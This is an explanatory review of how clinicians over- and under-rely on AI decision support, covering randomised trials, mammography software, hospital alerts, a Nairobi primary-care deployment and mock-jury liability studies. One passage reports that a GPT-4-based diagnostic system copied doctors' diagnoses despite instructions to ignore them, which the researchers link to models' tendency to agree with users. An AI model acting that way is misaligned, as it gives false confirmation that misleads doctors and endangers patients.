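It also left physicians with only about three untreated patients in the highly sensitive group, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. Their rating for that group, 69.5, was close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients. Some physicians may have reported how often patients recovered on the drug, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. They had more untreated patients in the less sensitive group, and their average rating for that group was almost exactly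 right.

The labels would have harmed patients if the disease had been real. About five more of the 30 less sensitive patients would have recovered if the physicians had treated them as often as the others.

In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. Another 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the highly sensitive patients and 37% of the rest. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, although the correct rating was zero.

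A shortage of untreated patients can't fully explain this result. A typical physician left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated, and about 18 of those would have recovered, which should have made the drug look doubtful. Physicians who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it higher, a common pattern when people judge a treatment for an illness that usually clears up by itself.

The experiments had no group that saw the same patients without labels or with labels from a human expert. An earlier study by the same researchers found a similar pattern among ordinary internet users, although it did not present the labels as coming from an AI. The mistake may therefore come from how people judge causes and have little to do with AI.

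Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels could have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing else about the patients, and nobody had told them whether the AI was reliable. This is a good defence of how they treated the first few patients, but a weaker one of the ratings they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. In practice, doctors know much more about their patients, but they rarely see the result of each decision immediately, and their patients differ in many other ways.

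### When good advice goes to waste

Other trials used a language model's real answers without adding errors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to work on up to six difficult cases, either with GPT-4 and their usual references or with the references alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) asked 92 physicians what to do next for patients in five cases, such as whether to order a biopsy or wait. Many of these questions had several acceptable answers. The table also includes a later trial, described below, of a version of GPT-4 designed to work with the doctor.

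| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment and next steps (mean score) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Collaborative system (mean score) | 75% | 82% as second opinion, 85% as first | 87% |

In the diagnosis trial, access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to physicians' scores (95% confidence interval −4 to 8 points). Automation bias can't explain this, because physicians who had copied the answers GPT-4 gave the researchers would have scored far higher. However, the physicians may not have seen answers that good, because the researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while a third of the physicians had used such a model at most once.

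Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, suggest another reason clinicians fail to benefit from good advice. The researchers watched 12 clinicians think aloud while working through cases with language models. The clinicians mostly used the models to look up facts or confirm what they already thought. They would scan an answer for one reassuring detail and move on, which could increase their confidence in a wrong diagnosis as easily as in a right one. They engaged more deeply when the researchers presented the model as a specialist who needed a proper clinical note. The study is too small to show how often good advice is missed in this way.

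In the treatment trial, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, so part of the gain may have come from thinking for longer. The marking also rewarded good suggestions but did not penalize bad ones, so, as Goh and colleagues point out, a language model's long answers could have raised scores simply by including more suggestions.

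In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) recorded what physicians thought before they saw the AI's answer, which neither of the other two trials did. They showed 50 physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain, together with an ECG, and asked four multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, the physicians either read a prepared reply from GPT-4 or questioned it themselves, and could then change their answers.

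The actor was a white man for half of the physicians and a Black woman for the other half. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in the first group and from 63% to 80% in the second, so these physicians were willing to take advice. The study covered a single patient and had no group that reconsidered without AI. GPT-4 couldn't view the ECG, so the researchers described to it a subtle abnormality that the physicians had to spot themselves. The researchers doubt that this mattered, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality.

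### An AI that compares its reasoning with the doctor's

If doctors don't benefit from good advice because they only skim it, a system that makes them compare it with their own reasoning might help. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* describes one that Everett, Bunning and colleagues built in late 2024 by giving GPT-4 detailed instructions, without retraining it. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case. The system then listed where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each proposed diagnosis and invited the doctor to discuss it.

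The trial randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own. With the analysis, physicians scored 85% if they saw it before and 82% if they saw it after, a difference that could be due to chance. The 75% score for physicians without AI comes from the initial answers of the group that saw the analysis after, so that group's improvement may include the benefit of looking at the case again.

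Everett and colleagues used the same cases and marking scheme as the earlier diagnosis trial, where ordinary GPT-4 had made no clear difference. They credit the design of their system for the improvement. That is plausible, since GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. But more of the physicians in their trial already had experience with AI, and none of them used ordinary GPT-4 for comparison.

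In the group that got a second opinion from the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%). Most of the falls were of one point out of four, so a lower score isn't always a negative consultation. Still, the rate is similar to the 6 to 11% in older studies of decision support.

The doctor's answers also influenced the system's own. When the system went second, it received the doctor's answers with instructions to ignore them in its own analysis. In a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. The researchers connect this with the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

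An AI that has copied a doctor's list of diagnoses adds almost no evidence for it, though the doctor could easily mistake the agreement for confirmation. Nearly all the physicians said the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their own list, including 97% of those who got a second opinion. At least some of that extra confidence was probably unjustified.

If the AI goes first, it can't copy the doctor's diagnosis, but the doctor sees the AI's view before forming their own. Doctors in the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which makes sense when the AI is usually right. With a less accurate AI, the same order could do more harm. A hospital could avoid both problems by having the doctor write down a diagnosis first and hiding it from the AI until the AI has produced its own.

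### What stronger models would change

Most of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are much weaker than the models doctors can use now. Doctors using a stronger model would encounter errors less often, but they would not necessarily respond differently to a planted error, because the researchers decide what that error is. Planted errors affected half of the cases in the Pakistani trials. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which an image-reading AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer.

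Fewer AI errors would also change which kind of failure matters most. The table applies the rates from Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study to 100 invented cases. Working alone, the doctor is right 70% of the time. The doctor adopts correct advice in 64% of the cases where it would fix a mistake, and gives up a right answer in 35% of the cases where the AI is wrong. The calculation assumes that the doctor and the AI err independently.

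| Outcome per 100 cases | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's mistake corrected | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Right answer given up (negative consultation) | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Correct advice rejected (underreliance) | 8.6 | 10.2 |

Underreliance is less than twice as common as negative consultation with the weaker model, but about eight times as common with the stronger one. Doctors might trust the stronger model more and check it less, but even if they gave up every correct answer it contradicted, they would lose only 3.5 correct answers per 100 cases.

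The calculation leaves out how serious the errors are and how hard they are to spot. A better model's remaining mistakes may be subtle and the kind doctors would also make. More of them would then be counted as agreement than as negative consultations. As models improved, trials that plant obvious errors would reveal less about the errors doctors meet in practice.

A newer model can also be worse on some questions. In the chest pain study, only 12% of the physicians initially answered the first question correctly by choosing to send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. GPT-4 recommended the emergency department throughout the study. When Goh and colleagues tried the same case on ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have confirmed the mistake most of the physicians had made.

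## What happened when decision support was deployed

In routine care, advice is usually wrong less often than in experiments with planted errors. Clinicians also have months or years to learn a tool, and their mistakes can harm real patients. Familiarity might help clinicians recognise a tool's weak points or lead them to stop looking for errors. Studies of tools in use can show whether care improved overall, but they rarely show why a particular clinician made an error.

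### Mammography software in the United States

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. The federal insurance programmes raised their payments for it in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of the screening mammograms of patients covered by Medicare, the programme mainly for people over 65. It cost more than $400 million a year.

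Early studies that favoured the software had tested whether it could mark cancers on selected images, not whether radiologists found more cancers with it. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a study of American clinics between 1998 and 2002 in which radiologists were less accurate overall with the software. At the seven clinics that adopted it, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Radiologists found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 women as before. A follow-up study in 2011 also found that more women were called back, with no gain in sensitivity.

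Those results might have reflected older film images and radiologists still learning the software. Lehman and colleagues therefore examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about four-fifths of them read with the software. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They correctly cleared about 91.5% of women without cancer either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change these results.

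One likely reason is the number of false marks. In the most optimistic case Lehman and colleagues consider, the software would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, along with 2,000 to 4,000 marks on harmless tissue. A radiologist reading 50 mammograms a day would dismiss 100 to 200 false marks daily, see one useful mark about every 20 working days, and probably overlook some of the useful ones.

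Radiologists may also have trusted the absence of a mark. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible growths abnormal when the software had not marked them. Such misses are called omission errors. The same radiologist could dismiss most marks and still find an unmarked image reassuring, so underreliance and automation bias may both be present even when a study finds no change in accuracy.

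There is some evidence of omission errors in routine practice too. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. But they often worked at different sites under the two conditions, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without the software, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result.

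### The Swedish screening trial

Newer software has done better in MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software used a risk score to assign each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious findings for them.

The trial enrolled 105,934 women. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the final results in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The results cover interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

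| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore didn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, but it ruled out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

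The gain in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. With AI, screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused symptoms. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have harmed the patient) or deaths from breast cancer.

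Radiologists in MASAI may still have missed cancers because the software gave a low score or no mark. The trial measured the net effect on cancer detection, and the losses evidently did not outweigh the gains. The trial's result is therefore compatible with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists.

Several differences could explain why AI helped in Sweden when the older software had not helped in the United States. The Swedish software was newer, and it directed radiologists' time towards riskier mammograms as well as marking them. Swedish radiologists were also much less inclined to call women back. They cleared 98.5% of healthy women with or without AI, compared with about 91.5% in Lehman and colleagues' study. MASAI was randomised, which makes its result more reliable, but it can't show which part of the system produced the benefit.

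### Sepsis warnings and alert fatigue

Hospital alerts also produce false alarms, and clinicians usually have less time to check them. Sánchez reports that a sepsis model already in hospital use had an area under the curve of only 0.63 in an independent test. This means that if one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't are chosen at random, the model gives the first a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

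Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, and the hospital sets the alert to fire for 10% of the others. If each group's scores form a bell curve and the two curves have the same width, the alert will fire for 95 patients without sepsis and about ten with it. Roughly nine in ten alerts will be false, and about 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis will get no alert.

A doctor who examines every flagged patient will usually find nothing. After enough false alarms, the doctor may start closing alerts without reading them, which is called alert fatigue. An alert for one of the ten patients who are developing sepsis looks the same as the others, so the doctor may dismiss it too.

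Doctors can reasonably give such an alert little weight, since it raises the probability of sepsis only from 5% to about 10%. But even a 10% risk may justify a quick look at the patient, because sepsis can kill. Alert fatigue becomes underreliance when doctors ignore an alert that deserved that look. Doctors who are used to ignoring these alerts can also come to ignore a more accurate one that appears in a similar window.

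In this example, a patient without an alert still has a 4.4% chance of developing sepsis, barely below the original 5%. A nurse who assumes that the system would have warned about a deteriorating patient is relying far too much on the absence of an alert. Frequent false alarms do not prevent this mistake, because staff learn from them to distrust alerts but do not learn how many patients the system misses.

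### Kidney alerts

Alerts can also fail when they are accurate. Many hospitals use an alert for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. It fires when a blood test shows a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes the first randomised trial of these alerts, at the University of Pennsylvania, with 1,201 patients in the alert group and 1,192 in usual care. The alerts made no difference to a combined measure of creatinine, dialysis and death. They also did not change how often doctors consulted a kidney specialist, repeated the blood test or prescribed drugs that can damage the kidneys.

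The doctors may have ignored the alerts, or they may already have noticed the blood results and begun to act on them. Either could explain why care did not change, but only the first involves underreliance.

A later trial in six American hospitals raised the possibility that alerts could cause harm. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* cites its 2021 finding that more patients died with alerts than with usual care in non-teaching hospitals. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* notes that the trial's results varied substantially between hospitals.

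These deaths are not a clear example of automation bias, because the alert reported a change in a blood test and did not propose a wrong diagnosis that doctors then accepted. It may have prompted unhelpful treatment or distracted staff from a more urgent problem. The excess deaths could also be due to chance, since they appeared in one group of hospitals. If the alerts did cause the deaths, then an accurate warning can do harm when staff lack a good response to it.

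*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covered 13 studies and 41,837 patients and found that alerts were not associated with fewer deaths. They were associated with less worsening of the kidney injury, more specialist consultations, more dialysis and less use of certain painkillers that can harm the kidneys. Doctors evidently respond to some alerts, but not every response benefits the patient.

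*Automated Electronic Alert* counts ten studies without random assignment, seven of which reported better outcomes for patients, while the randomised trials suggested less benefit. Hospitals often introduce alerts together with staff training and treatment checklists, so comparing patients before and after can't separate the effect of the alert from the effects of the other changes.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

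The same weakness affects the best-known evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills. During a colonoscopy, software can highlight possible growths on the live video. Researchers judge performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which AI raised this rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

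A Polish study published in 2025 examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. According to Sánchez, the detection rate fell from 28.4% before the clinics began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards. The doctors had no AI advice to follow, so the drop was not automation bias. But if their skills had declined, they would be less able to notice when an AI had missed a growth.

The fall of six percentage points may have other causes. The patients before and after were different people, and the detection rate depends heavily on who is examined and where. Even without AI, the rates in the two trials differed by 20 points. Workload, staffing or equipment could also have changed over the same period.

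Selection could also explain the lower detection rate without AI. Once a clinic has AI, doctors may leave it off for certain kinds of patients or examinations. If those patients had fewer adenomas, the rate would fall even if every doctor searched as carefully as before.

Even a real decline in performance may reflect a change in habit rather than a loss of skill. Doctors used to seeing growths highlighted may search less actively when the highlighting is missing, but still recognise an adenoma if they look at it. A few reminders might correct this habit, whereas a lost skill would require retraining. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign later examinations to have AI or not, include clinics that never adopted it, and test the doctors on the same recorded videos before and after adoption.

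Sánchez treats the study as an early signal that needs further research. The study is a good reason to keep measuring how well doctors perform without AI, but weak evidence about how much skill they lose.

### A safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers diagnose and treat most patients. These officers have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and often have no senior colleague to consult. In February 2024, Penda introduced a language-model assistant called AI Consult. In its first version, clinicians had to click a button to get comments on a patient's notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used this version in only about 60% of visits and often did not follow correct advice.

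Clinicians also sometimes followed bad advice. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of these appeared in the clinician's final notes. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all cases, although the tool's treatment guidance almost always matched local guidelines.

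This is the clearest evidence from routine care that clinicians may adopt harmful AI advice. It covers only what they wrote and doesn't establish that any patient was harmed. Some clinicians might have chosen the same treatment without the tool.

Reviews of the tool found different rates of harmful advice. Penda's own team had earlier reviewed 100 cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 that had enough information to assess. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000, so either the reviewers applied different standards or the tool's advice changed between the two reviews.

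In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with automatic checks. As a clinician finishes each part of the record, GPT-4o reviews it and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow offers comments the clinician can open, and red opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician can then change the plan or leave it. Michigan Public (2026) describes how the tool led Njeri, a clinical officer, to listen to an infant's heart. Njeri heard a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, and said that "on any other day" it would have gone unnoticed.

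Penda randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the warnings, and Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated a sample of the notes without knowing which group they came from. They found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the warnings and 35% without, a relative reduction of 16%. They found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the warnings and 57% without, a relative reduction of 13%.

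The physicians judged written records, not patients, and two physicians often disagreed about whether the same record contained an error. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Patients in both groups reported similar recoveries. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Ignored warnings and the pressure to comply

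At first, even red warnings changed little. Between 35 and 40% of visits in each group ended with a red warning unresolved. The researchers could measure this in the comparison group because Penda had kept the tool running invisibly there, recording the warnings those clinicians would have received.

Penda had already tried to prevent alert fatigue. In early tests, the tool raised red warnings for details that clinicians rarely recorded, so the team made the criteria more lenient. Because of a software fault, closing one warning also triggered another. In the live clinics, the tool sometimes responded too slowly for clinicians to use its advice, so underreliance can result from poor timing as well as distrust.

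Penda then made the tool faster, appointed colleagues to encourage its use and showed clinicians how their rates of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the group that saw the warnings and stayed at about 40% in the group that did not.

That is an improvement only to the extent that the warnings were right. The table shows the share of visits in which physicians found an error, grouped by the final colour for that part of the record. It combines results for clinicians who could see the colours and those who couldn't.

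| Final colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative, but physicians found no treatment error in about a third of the visits that ended in red, and they did find one in a third of the visits that ended in green. A clinician under pressure to clear every warning might change a sound plan, which would be a commission error. A target for appropriate reliance would also have to reward clinicians for rejecting wrong warnings.

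### Whether patients did better

A randomised trial followed from April to July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues analysed 9,347 patients treated by 103 clinical officers. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

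Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure in the AI group were 0.77 times those in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One of the 16 clinics supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. Neither the raw nor the adjusted figures show a clear effect.

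The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. If failures had fallen by the same proportion as errors did in Korom and colleagues' study, from 2.0% to about 1.7%, the trial would have needed more than 30,000 patients in each group to detect the change reliably. Many primary care patients also recover despite a mistake in their treatment, so fewer errors might not visibly change outcomes within two weeks.

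Reviewers rated the AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. This supports the earlier finding of better records, but the trial does not show that patients benefited.

A panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. It judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and the other 40 neutral. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases.

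Even if clinicians had followed all 42 pieces of bad advice, commission errors would make up few of those 716 responses. At least 634 of the responses concerned advice the panel had approved, which suggests that underreliance was the more common failure. But partial adherence is hard to judge from a count, because a clinician might sensibly accept one part of a warning and reject another. The tool's designers also reserved red for serious concerns, so these figures may not apply to its more routine advice.

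### Warning after a decision and answering before it

The timing of a tool's advice affects which errors are likely. The Nairobi tool reviews what a clinician has already entered, while a chatbot, or a mark placed on a scan before the clinician opens it, can supply an answer before the clinician has formed one.

Clinicians who see the system's advice before forming a plan can anchor on it, while those who already have a plan are more likely to dismiss advice, good or bad. Penda found that clinicians were uncomfortable reversing a plan they had already explained to the patient, so it moved the checks earlier.

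Warning only about problems also saves attention, provided that most warnings are worth reading, but clinicians may treat the lack of a warning as approval. An early version of AI Consult showed nothing when it found no problems, and clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Penda added a green tick so that they wouldn't have to wait. A tick reassures more explicitly than a blank screen, so it could encourage omission errors when the tool has missed something.

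Researchers could test this with Korom and colleagues' data. Because the tool also ran invisibly in the comparison group, they could compare clinicians who saw a green tick on a flawed plan with clinicians whose tick was hidden. If those who saw the tick were less likely to correct the plan later, the tick would be causing omission errors.

AI Consult checks the patient's history before the clinician enters a diagnosis, so an early warning can influence later decisions in the same visit. Clinicians may also learn from the tool. The share of visits that drew a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35% in the group with warnings, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. These clinicians may have become better at avoiding mistakes, or better at writing notes that satisfied the software. Observing them for a period without the tool would help distinguish between the two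 explanations.

### Why records rarely reveal automation bias

Most medical records contain the clinician's final decision but not what they would have decided without the software. Suppose an AI wrongly suggested pneumonia and the doctor diagnosed pneumonia. The doctor may have abandoned a correct diagnosis, had no opinion until the suggestion appeared, or made the same mistake independently. The record looks the same in all three cases, but only the first is a negative consultation.

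Counting every error that matches a wrong AI suggestion would greatly exaggerate automation bias, because doctors often make the same mistake without seeing the suggestion, as they did in the Spanish simulation of primary care. A hospital can make a similar comparison by running a tool but hiding its output from some clinicians, as Penda did. Few medical records are set up for this, and some don't even keep the AI's output.

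The effect may also be small compared with ordinary error. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 5% of patients, and an AI is wrong in 5% of cases. If every 100 wrong outputs cause 12 extra errors, as in the older experiments that Goddard pooled, the AI's mistakes would raise the overall error rate from 5.0% to 5.6%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 22,000 visits in each group, even if researchers knew the correct diagnosis every time. If the AI's correct advice prevented as many errors as its mistakes caused, the overall rate would not change.

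Reports of harm to patients are no easier to interpret. During Korom and colleagues' study, Penda staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven of them about patients in the AI group. In three of the seven, the tool issued a warning that might have prevented or reduced the harm. One of these patients was an infant who died after the tool recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The clinician may never have seen the warnings, which did not appear reliably at that stage. In three other cases, the tool failed to suggest a safer course. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice created a new risk.

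The later trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths across both groups, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. With no such case among the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group, the tool could still harm as many as about one in 1,600 patients.

None of these deployment studies documents a patient who was harmed because a clinician followed wrong AI advice. Automation bias did cause harm when the nurse trusted a dispensing cabinet's screen over the medication record, but the cabinet was not an AI system. Similar cases involving AI may go unreported, because a clinician who accepts a wrong suggestion has no reason to report it unless someone later discovers the mistake and checks what the software advised.

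## Mock juries, liability and the rules on human review

A doctor's mistake is easier to discover when they reject correct advice than when they accept wrong advice, because the rejection may leave evidence. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep AI findings permanently on their stored images. If the doctor in the brain scan example decides the bright spot is calcium and the patient turns out to be bleeding, the patient's lawyer can show a jury the box the software drew around the spot.

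The prospect of a lawsuit therefore gives doctors a reason to follow AI advice. If the doctor and the software both miss a bleed, the doctor can argue that the software didn't detect it either, but a doctor who wrongly overrules the software seems to have ignored a warning. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress, affecting more than half.

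Jurors also look at the scan knowing how the case ended. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that even lay jurors can see an abnormality once someone points it out, and are then reluctant to excuse an expert for missing it. An AI flag points out the abnormality to the radiologist while there is still time to act.

### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues tested how much a flag matters in a 2025 study in NEJM AI. They asked 1,334 American adults to judge an invented lawsuit against a radiologist. In one case the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other a lung cancer. Each participant read one of five versions of one case and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Answering "no" meant siding with the plaintiff, the patient or the patient's family.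 The table gives the share who did so, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
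| It flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist had overruled an AI that flagged the abnormality, the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff rose by 16.6 percentage points in the brain case and 13.5 in the cancer case, compared with no AI. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, participants were only slightly more lenient toward the radiologist than when there was no AI, and the difference could be due to chance.

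In the brain case, the share of participants siding with the plaintiff was 24 points lower among those who knew that half of the AI's flags were false, and close to the share with no AI. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and sympathise more with the radiologist once they know it makes mistakes. In the cancer case, the share was only six or seven points lower among participants who knew the error rates, a difference that could be due to chance with about 136 people in each group.

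Bernstein's explanation fits the 50% figure better than the 1% figure. People who learned that the AI's "clear" results were right 99% of the time had more reason to trust it, yet they were more lenient towards the radiologist. They may have reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if such a reliable system missed it. That reasoning is sound only if the system is good at finding bleeds, which the 1% figure doesn't establish. If one scan in 100 contains a bleed, software that never flags anything will also be wrong in 1% of its "clear" results.

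The 50% figure is also a weaker excuse than it may sound. If half of all flags are correct, a flagged patient has an even chance of having a bleed, which is a strong reason to look again or ask a colleague.

Both cases concern an abnormality that the radiologist missed, not a healthy patient harmed because a doctor followed a false flag, so they can't show whether following the software is legally safe. An older experiment, described in Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, comes closer. Legal scholars asked 2,000 American adults about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. The scholars concluded that doctors who follow advice to give a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from a lawsuit than many people think.

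### Reading the scan twice

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a follow-up that the same team published in Nature Health in March 2026. In the study's scenario, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating physician must rule out a brain bleed before giving a drug that would worsen it. The AI flags the scan, the radiologist reports no bleed, and the drug causes irreversible damage.

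Some of the 282 participants were told that the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag. The others were told that the radiologist read it without the AI, then saw the flag and read it again, reaching the same wrong answer both times. In the single-reading group, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the plaintiff, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the two-reading group. The 53% is close to the 56.3% who sided with the plaintiff in the first study when the radiologist had no AI.

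The patient suffered the same injury either way, so participants seem to have responded to how careful the radiologist was. But the radiologist who read the scan twice also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, as well as taking more time. A third version, with both readings after the flag, would show which of these differences mattered.

A first reading without the AI also has a medical purpose, since it helps keep the radiologist from anchoring on the software's answer. The extra work depends on how often the software flags something. If the radiologist rereads only flagged scans, and the software flags 30 of every 100 as in the earlier example, the radiologist does 130 readings instead of 100. In the follow-up, though, the second reading reduced blame without correcting the mistake. A hospital could adopt the routine for its legal benefit and have radiologists rush through the second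 reading.

### From an online questionnaire to a court

Because researchers assigned the versions at random, the differences between groups are good evidence of how people react to a short written case. But the percentages don't predict how often radiologists would lose in court. Real jurors hear expert witnesses argue about what a competent radiologist would have seen, and hear lawyers cross-examine them. The two sides would also dispute whether the AI's published error rate applied to that hospital and that patient.

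Jurors also have to reach a verdict together, which could magnify the effect of a flag. Suppose a court draws 12 people at random from a population like the one in the brain-bleed study. The plaintiff would start with a majority in about 56% of juries if the case involved no AI, and in about 92% if the AI had flagged the bleed. If the initial majority usually prevailed, a 17-point gap in individual judgments would become a 36-point gap in verdicts. Expert testimony might narrow that gap.

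There are few real cases to compare. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that most malpractice claims are settled out of court and kept off the public record, and that the rest take years. New imaging technology has also taken time to reach the courts. In Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, the first over CT after eight years and the first over MRI after four, according to Berlin's data cited in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

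Even so, mock jurors' reactions may affect cases that never reach a jury. Lawyers decide whether to settle partly by guessing what a jury would do, and their likely response is part of what doctors consider when deciding whether to overrule an AI's flag.

### Caution and defensive medicine

A doctor who orders another scan after an AI tool flags a finding may be acting in the patient's interest, or may be practicing defensive medicine, which means ordering a test or treatment mainly to avoid blame when the patient would be better off without it. The threshold model helps to distinguish the two.

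Suppose the burden of a follow-up scan, including radiation, delay and worry, is one-fiftieth of the benefit of catching a bleed. The scan is worthwhile if the chance of a bleed is above 2%. A doctor who also fears a lawsuit, and counts it as a loss equal to the patient's, will order the scan if the chance is above 1%. The scans this doctor orders when the chance is between 1% and 2% are defensive.

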